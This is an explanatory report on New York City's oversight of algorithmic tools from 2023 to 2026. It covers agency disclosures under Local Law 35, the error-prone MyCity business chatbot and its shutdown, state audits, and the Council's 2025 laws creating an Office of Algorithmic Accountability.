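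Some of the agencies' answers were hard to interpret. A vendor listed as "NA" could mean that the agency had built the tool itself or that it had not answered the question, as Foard acknowledged in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on interpretation of 'NA' responses in Local Law 35 reports* (2024). He said OTI was writing a style guide to remove the ambiguity. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) still lists the vendor of Adobe Express, an image generator made by Adobe, as "N/A". By the following year, the city's child welfare agency was writing "None" for the tools it had built itself. Agencies also do not have to disclose what they paid for a tool, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024).

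The police department's reporting raised more serious questions. Its entry on facial recognition named one vendor, DataWorks, but Gutiérrez said public materials showed that the department had also used another company's tools. Foard had no insight into this, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on NYPD's reporting of facial recognition tools* (2024). DataWorks was still the only vendor listed for 2025.

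Gutiérrez also asked about ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts the police to possible gunfire. The NYC Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024) had found that its alerts matched confirmed shootings only 13 percent of the time. She asked whether OTI used such findings when an agency was about to renew a contract. Foard replied that the purpose of Local Law 35 was transparency and "inventorying", though OTI could advise agencies that wanted help, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on ShotSpotter tool used by NYPD* (2024). The ShotSpotter entry in the 2025 list omits the 13 percent figure and states that "Notifications are sent for confirmed gunfire". "Confirmed" here appears to mean that acoustic experts have reviewed the sound, since the entry does not mention anyone finding evidence of a shooting.

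The reports did help the committee on one point. At a hearing in February 2025, Gutiérrez recalled that the police had testified in December 2023 that they were not using AI. Michael Gerber, answering for the department, confirmed that it reported three technologies that used AI in some form: ShotSpotter, facial recognition and Patternizr, which looks for similar crimes that may form a pattern. He insisted that this was not "AI predictive policing", according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's use of AI technologies in Patternizer, ShotSpotter, and facial recognition* (2025). The department had used all three since 2016 or earlier, so the 2023 testimony was wrong if Gutiérrez remembered it correctly.

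Disclosure grew a great deal after these exchanges. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), published in March 2026, covers a record number of tools:

| Calendar year | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

The 56 percent increase in reported tools in the last year may overstate the growth in the city's use of AI, because OTI had told agencies to count tools that create or edit information for the public, and more offices were taking part. The city comptroller's office, for example, filed for the first time and listed Google Translate, which it had used since 2014. Of the 58 agencies that filed, 39 reported no tools.

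The entries also became more informative, partly because of the AI Action Plan. OTI used its research for the plan to add six questions to the reports for 2024. In the summer of 2025 it held four sessions in Queens libraries, keeping Foard's promise to meet people in person. It then added questions about how often agencies use each tool and how much autonomy the tool has. The police answered "Not specified" to the question about frequency for all three of their tools.

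The reports still give little information about whether the tools work. One of the most consequential tools is a model that the child welfare agency uses to choose about 3,000 of its 50,000 yearly investigations for an extra quality review, based on the predicted risk of severe harm to a child. The model's entry explains this clearly and gives the number of past observations on which the agency tested it (205,241), but not how accurate the predictions were. OTI said in the 2023 plan that it might expand the reports to cover performance, and it marked that action complete in 2024.

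### The MyCity chatbot

OTI could say that another agency was responsible for most of these tools, but not for the chatbot that Adams unveiled with the plan in October 2023. Fraser later told the committee that people within OTI had led the project and helped build it, so OTI both wrote the city's AI principles and operated the tool.

The chatbot answered questions from business owners on MyCity, the city's website for services and benefits. It drew on more than 2,000 city web pages about business, according to the New York City Mayor's Office, and was meant to save people from searching them. In late March 2024, the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was giving advice that would lead businesses to break the law. For example, it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

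That same month, OTI published its principles, beginning with validity and reliability. Adams admitted that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to Fortune's *New York City AI chatbot telling businesses to break law* (2024). The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that his chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to early MapQuest, which she said had also made mistakes and was now "almost perfected". Days after the first reports, the chatbot was still telling store owners they could refuse cash, which the Council had banned in 2020, and giving the minimum wage as $15 when it had risen to $16, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint.

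Improving software after launch is reasonable, but the business owners testing this version could be fined for following its advice. OTI added a disclaimer and moved the chatbot from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model to GPT-4. At a hearing on MyCity on 30 September 2024, Gutiérrez said people had still been getting inaccurate answers the week before, on matters as basic as where to find a permit, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024).

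Fraser called the chatbot a first-phase test in a limited area (citymeetings.nyc, *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality*, 2024). He said that OTI collected data on the questions people asked and the accuracy of the answers (citymeetings.nyc, *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity*, 2024). He also confirmed that OTI was already planning to extend the chatbot to other subjects (citymeetings.nyc, *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities*, 2024). At the October hearing four weeks later, Council Member Erik Bottcher questioned Foard about the chatbot's accuracy and testing.

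OTI went ahead with expanding the chatbot to cover city services in general in March 2025, according to the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*. By then, the chatbot had stayed online for almost a year after the first reports of illegal advice. The committee had raised the problem at two hearings but could not make OTI withdraw the tool or publish its accuracy data.

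In January 2026 Zohran Mamdani, who had just succeeded Adams as mayor, named the chatbot as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. His spokesperson confirmed that the administration would take it down and said that a member of the transition team had seen the reporting on it, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). The city shut it down in February, nearly two years after journalists first documented its errors. By the administration's account, the reasons were money and press coverage, and OTI's principles and draft risk process do not seem to have played a part.

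### The state comptroller's two audits

In a critical audit in February 2023, the state comptroller's auditors examined AI governance at four city agencies, including the education and buildings departments, and made three recommendations. In an August 2026 follow-up, they found that the city had only partially implemented each one.

State auditors credited the city with defining AI, issuing preliminary guidance on generative AI, convening the steering committee and starting a risk assessment process, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). These were all actions in the plan, so the findings support OTI's claim that it had built something where little existed before. But the auditors repeatedly raised concerns that the city's policies were voluntary and relied on self-reporting. City & State (2026) reported that the city was carrying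 out risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis" and relying on agencies to say which AI tools they used. Gutiérrez had made both criticisms at the October 2024 hearing.

OTI's spokesperson, Ray Legendre, said the office was reviewing the comptroller's recommendations. He pointed to the record number of tools in the March report and said OTI would build on it under its new chief technology officer, Lisa Gelobter. His answer is fair on disclosure, although the agencies compiled the list of tools themselves. It does not address the voluntary risk assessments.

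## The laws of 2025 and what became of them

The Council had already passed a law to replace the city's voluntary risk assessments when state auditors criticized them in August 2026. On 25 November 2025, thirteen months after Foard's testimony, the Committee on Technology amended and approved Intros 199, 926 and 1024, according to the meeting record in tldrgov's *Committee on Technology* (2025). The full Council passed the three bills, together called the GUARD Act (Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure), the same day.

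Intro 199 passed the committee by 4 votes to 0 and the Council by 48 to 0, according to intro.nyc. Paladino and Holden, who had both questioned Foard, voted for it.

Gutiérrez made much the same case for the package as she had to Foard. In an interview for StateScoop's *New York City Council passes landmark AI oversight package* (2025), she praised the AI Action Plan's "really good set of pillars" but said they were "just recommendations" that nobody was going to enforce. She also said the administration had not been forthcoming about its contracts or about whether anyone had checked its tools for bias. She had concluded that OTI should not oversee AI alone and that the new office "had to be separate".

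Her press release was harsher. In it, the Council said that agencies had been deploying tools "with no centralized review", which is an exaggeration, since OTI reviewed software for security and privacy. The Council also said that agencies had often been unable to deploy tools at all. The second point is stronger than it may seem, because a cautious agency without clear rules may avoid even a harmless tool.

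The bills became Local Laws 188, 193 and 195 of 2025, according to intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* (2025), which does not show whether Adams signed them. Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* reports that a bill also becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days, and that Adams's spokesperson did not respond to a question about his plans. The majority was probably large enough to override a veto.

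### What the new office must do

Intro 199, now Local Law 188, creates the Office of Algorithmic Accountability. According to intro.nyc's summary of the amended bill, the office must:

1. assess the risks of a tool's intended use before an agency deploys it
2. analyze the tools that agencies use
3. run a public platform where people can comment on a particular tool or ask about it
4. set up a procedure for complaints about the city's use of algorithmic tools
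5. conduct "corrective action" related to the city's use of a tool
6. send the Council and the mayor a summary of its assessments

Much of this was in the 2024 draft, but corrective action is new. Maestro, of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, had criticized the office proposed in the draft as purely advisory, and Gutiérrez agreed that it should do more, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion on the role of the office of algorithmic data integrity* (2024). They also discussed whether the office should be able to examine a tool's code.

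The value of the change depends on whether corrective action includes suspending a tool over an agency's objections, which is the power Maestro wanted. If the office needs the agency's consent, it will be closer to the adviser in the 2024 draft. The Council did not clarify this in its public summary of the law, although Gutiérrez called the new standards "enforceable".

The Council also tied the risk assessment to a tool's intended use, whereas the draft had called only for an assessment of the tool. This matters for general-purpose software, since a translation program might be good enough for a notice about park hours but dangerous for medical instructions. The new wording partly addresses Foard's argument that AI was too varied for uniform requirements.

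The office can also take a broader range of complaints. Under the draft, it would have investigated outcomes that might be unlawfully discriminatory. The summary of the final bill covers complaints about the city's use of algorithmic tools in general, so a business owner misled by a chatbot should be able to file one. But the change does little to address Foard's concern that the office would duplicate the work of the Commission on Human Rights, because people can presumably still complain to the office about discrimination.

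The Council did not give way on the yearly reports under Local Law 35 either. Foard had wanted to keep OTI's arrangements for compiling them, but the Council said that Local Law 35 and all future AI programs would "fit into this office". OTI was still managing the reports in March 2026, according to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *LL35 Report 2025* (2026).

In 2024, Schwarz of the NYCLU asked for a requirement to tell people when a tool helped make a decision about them. The Council's summaries mention no such requirement. People can complain to the office about a decision, but they first have to find out that an algorithm was involved.

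### Binding standards and a narrower list

Intro 926, now Local Law 193, requires the office to set "basic compliance standards" for agencies that develop, buy, deploy or use AI that affects the public, according to the New York City Council (2025). The standards must cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. StateScoop reported that the evaluation must happen before launch.

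Menin's 2024 version would have required the city to write formal rules, and Foard had objected that OTI would waste time amending them. Standards may be easier to update, if OTI can issue them without the city's rulemaking process. The limit to AI that affects the public also resembles a request by Lozano of Tech:NYC, who had asked the Council to leave out simple software. But Foard had mainly wanted to keep OTI's guidance flexible, and the Council overruled him on that.

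The standards could matter most when agencies buy software. The Council passed Intro 926 less than six weeks after OTI dropped its deadline for contract standards, and assigned another office to set standards for AI purchases.

The Council also left the hard details to that office. It named the subjects of the standards but didn't say, for example, how often a tool may be wrong or how large a difference between racial groups is acceptable. Maestro's complaint about missing standards and audit criteria, which Route Fifty repeated after the vote, therefore still largely applies. Leaving such numbers out of a statute makes sense, because the right error rate for inspecting facades is probably not the right one for investigating parents. But a mayor who dislikes the law could weaken it by letting the office write lax standards.

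Intro 1024 changed the most. Local Law 195 requires a list of the AI systems that the office has assessed before deployment, rather than a list of approved tools. This meets Foard's objection to "blanket approval" and should reduce Gosdigian's concern that agencies would treat a listing as permission to use a tool for any purpose.

The public may learn less from the new list, however. A system could appear on it even after a bad assessment, so readers will need the findings as well as the name. StateScoop overstated the list's scope by describing it as covering every AI tool the city uses. The list covers assessments made before deployment, so it might never include, for instance, the police department's facial recognition software, which has been in use for years. The Council addressed that software separately earlier in 2025 by enacting Local Law 55, which concerns a police policy on facial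 recognition and regular audits of compliance with it.

John Paul Farmer, chief technology officer under de Blasio, had more practical doubts. He told Route Fifty he would be watching whether City Hall gave the office real authority and a place in its approval process, and whether reviews were fast enough for agencies. He also asked whether agencies would be free to test tools, especially low-risk ones. Agencies often cannot judge a tool without trying it, so a long review before any trial could keep them from adopting useful software. The MyCity chatbot is a good reason to limit such trials to people who know they are testing a tool.

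Alongside the laws, the Council funded 22 community organizations to teach residents about AI and collect their views. The groups planned to train more than 400 community leaders and hold over 100 listening sessions by June 2026, according to Government Technology's *New York City Council Sets Up a New AI Oversight Office*.

### A study of city jobs

The Council did less about AI's effect on the city's own workforce. On 26 June 2025, the Committee on Technology and the Committee on Civil Service and Labor held a joint hearing on automation and city jobs, according to tldrgov. The committees considered Council Member Nantasha Williams's Intro 1066, which began as a proposal for a task force on AI and the civil service, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1066* (2024).

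Keith Powers's Intro 1099 would have given the Council yearly figures on the jobs each tool had eliminated or changed. The bill never left the Committee on Technology and lapsed when the session ended, according to intro.nyc.

The labor committee amended and approved Intro 1066 on 18 December 2025, according to tldrgov's *Committee on Civil Service and Labor* (2025), and the full Council passed it that day. Adams left office two weeks later. The bill went back to the Council unsigned on 20 January 2026, under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, and became Local Law 25 of 2026.

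The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires OTI to study how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect city employees in hiring and daily work. OTI must include any feedback it receives from employees and report its findings and any recommendations to the mayor and the Speaker, after which the law expires.

A single study fits Foard's argument that one tool rarely has a clear effect on staff numbers. It could also capture changes that a count of lost jobs would miss, such as an employee spending the day correcting a chatbot's drafts. But the Council will not get the regular figures that Powers wanted, and it may wait a long time for the study. OTI must report within three months of finishing it, but the law sets no deadline for finishing.

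The law also uses Local Law 35's definition of an algorithmic tool, which excludes software used only for internal management. That could leave out some of the chatbots that office workers use most. In practice, it is unclear what the exclusion covers, because at least one agency and four mayoral offices reported using ChatGPT in 2025 for tasks such as drafting emails, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*. OTI can study more than the law requires.

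### The Mamdani administration

The Council's leadership was also changing when Mamdani inherited the GUARD Act. Menin, the sponsor of Intro 926, was Speaker by mid-January, according to the New York City Council's *Minutes of the Proceedings for the Stated Meeting* (2026). Gutiérrez stayed on the Council but no longer chairs the Committee on Technology. Before Mamdani took office, her office was drafting a memo for his transition team to keep the new oversight office from stalling.

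The administration's appointments were encouraging for her side. Lisa Gelobter, a computer scientist, took over OTI as chief technology officer. City Hall also hired Rashida Richardson, a civil rights attorney who has researched AI's social effects, as senior adviser on technology, according to City & State's *City Hall hires expert on AI and privacy*. Both work under Julia Kerson, the deputy mayor for operations. Fraser reported directly to Adams, so OTI's head is now one step further from the mayor.

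In July 2026, Gutiérrez told City & State, "I genuinely feel like we're in a better position," and said Gelobter seemed excited about guardrails. Mamdani says he does not use ChatGPT or Claude. His spokesperson, Jeremy Edwards, said the administration would use AI "only where it demonstrably improves life for New Yorkers", and not at the expense of workers, the environment or civil rights.

Taken literally, that is a stricter test than anything in OTI's principles, but it is unclear who has been applying it. City Hall and OTI did not respond when City & State asked whether they had found any inappropriate uses of AI apart from the MyCity chatbot. Existing uses have largely continued, and the Department of Transportation is expanding a trial of AI sensors that analyze street traffic. Mamdani has also started a program to hire technologists to build tools inside government. That could make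 some systems easier to inspect, since the city would not have to ask a vendor how they work.

The administration went further on AI in schools, under heavy pressure. Parents, teachers and a bipartisan majority of Council members had called for a moratorium, and the city had postponed its own guidance past an initial June deadline. In September 2026 it announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

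The Office of Algorithmic Accountability has been slower. The law required it by June 2026, and OTI gave the Council the same date in testimony in March. The fact that OTI testified about the office suggests that it is at least partly responsible for setting it up, though Gutiérrez wanted the office to be separate from OTI. In July, City & State found no sign that the office existed, although the new city budget had $1.4 million for six employees. City Hall said the work was moving ahead. By late August it had announced nothing further, according to City & State.

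Six people is a small staff for these duties. Agencies reported 86 algorithmic tools for 2025, and the office must also assess new ones, write the standards and handle complaints. It could cope by focusing on the tools that can do the most harm, but if every minor tool needs a full assessment, agencies may face the delays Farmer worried about.

The delay also leaves gaps that the laws were supposed to fill. DiNapoli said in August that the city still "lacks consistent citywide standards" and has no formal process for public concerns about AI. His auditors were describing the city as of April, before the office was due, but City Hall has not announced standards or a process since. Agencies still have only OTI's voluntary principles on fairness and reliability, which OTI reissued five weeks after the Council voted for mandatory standards.
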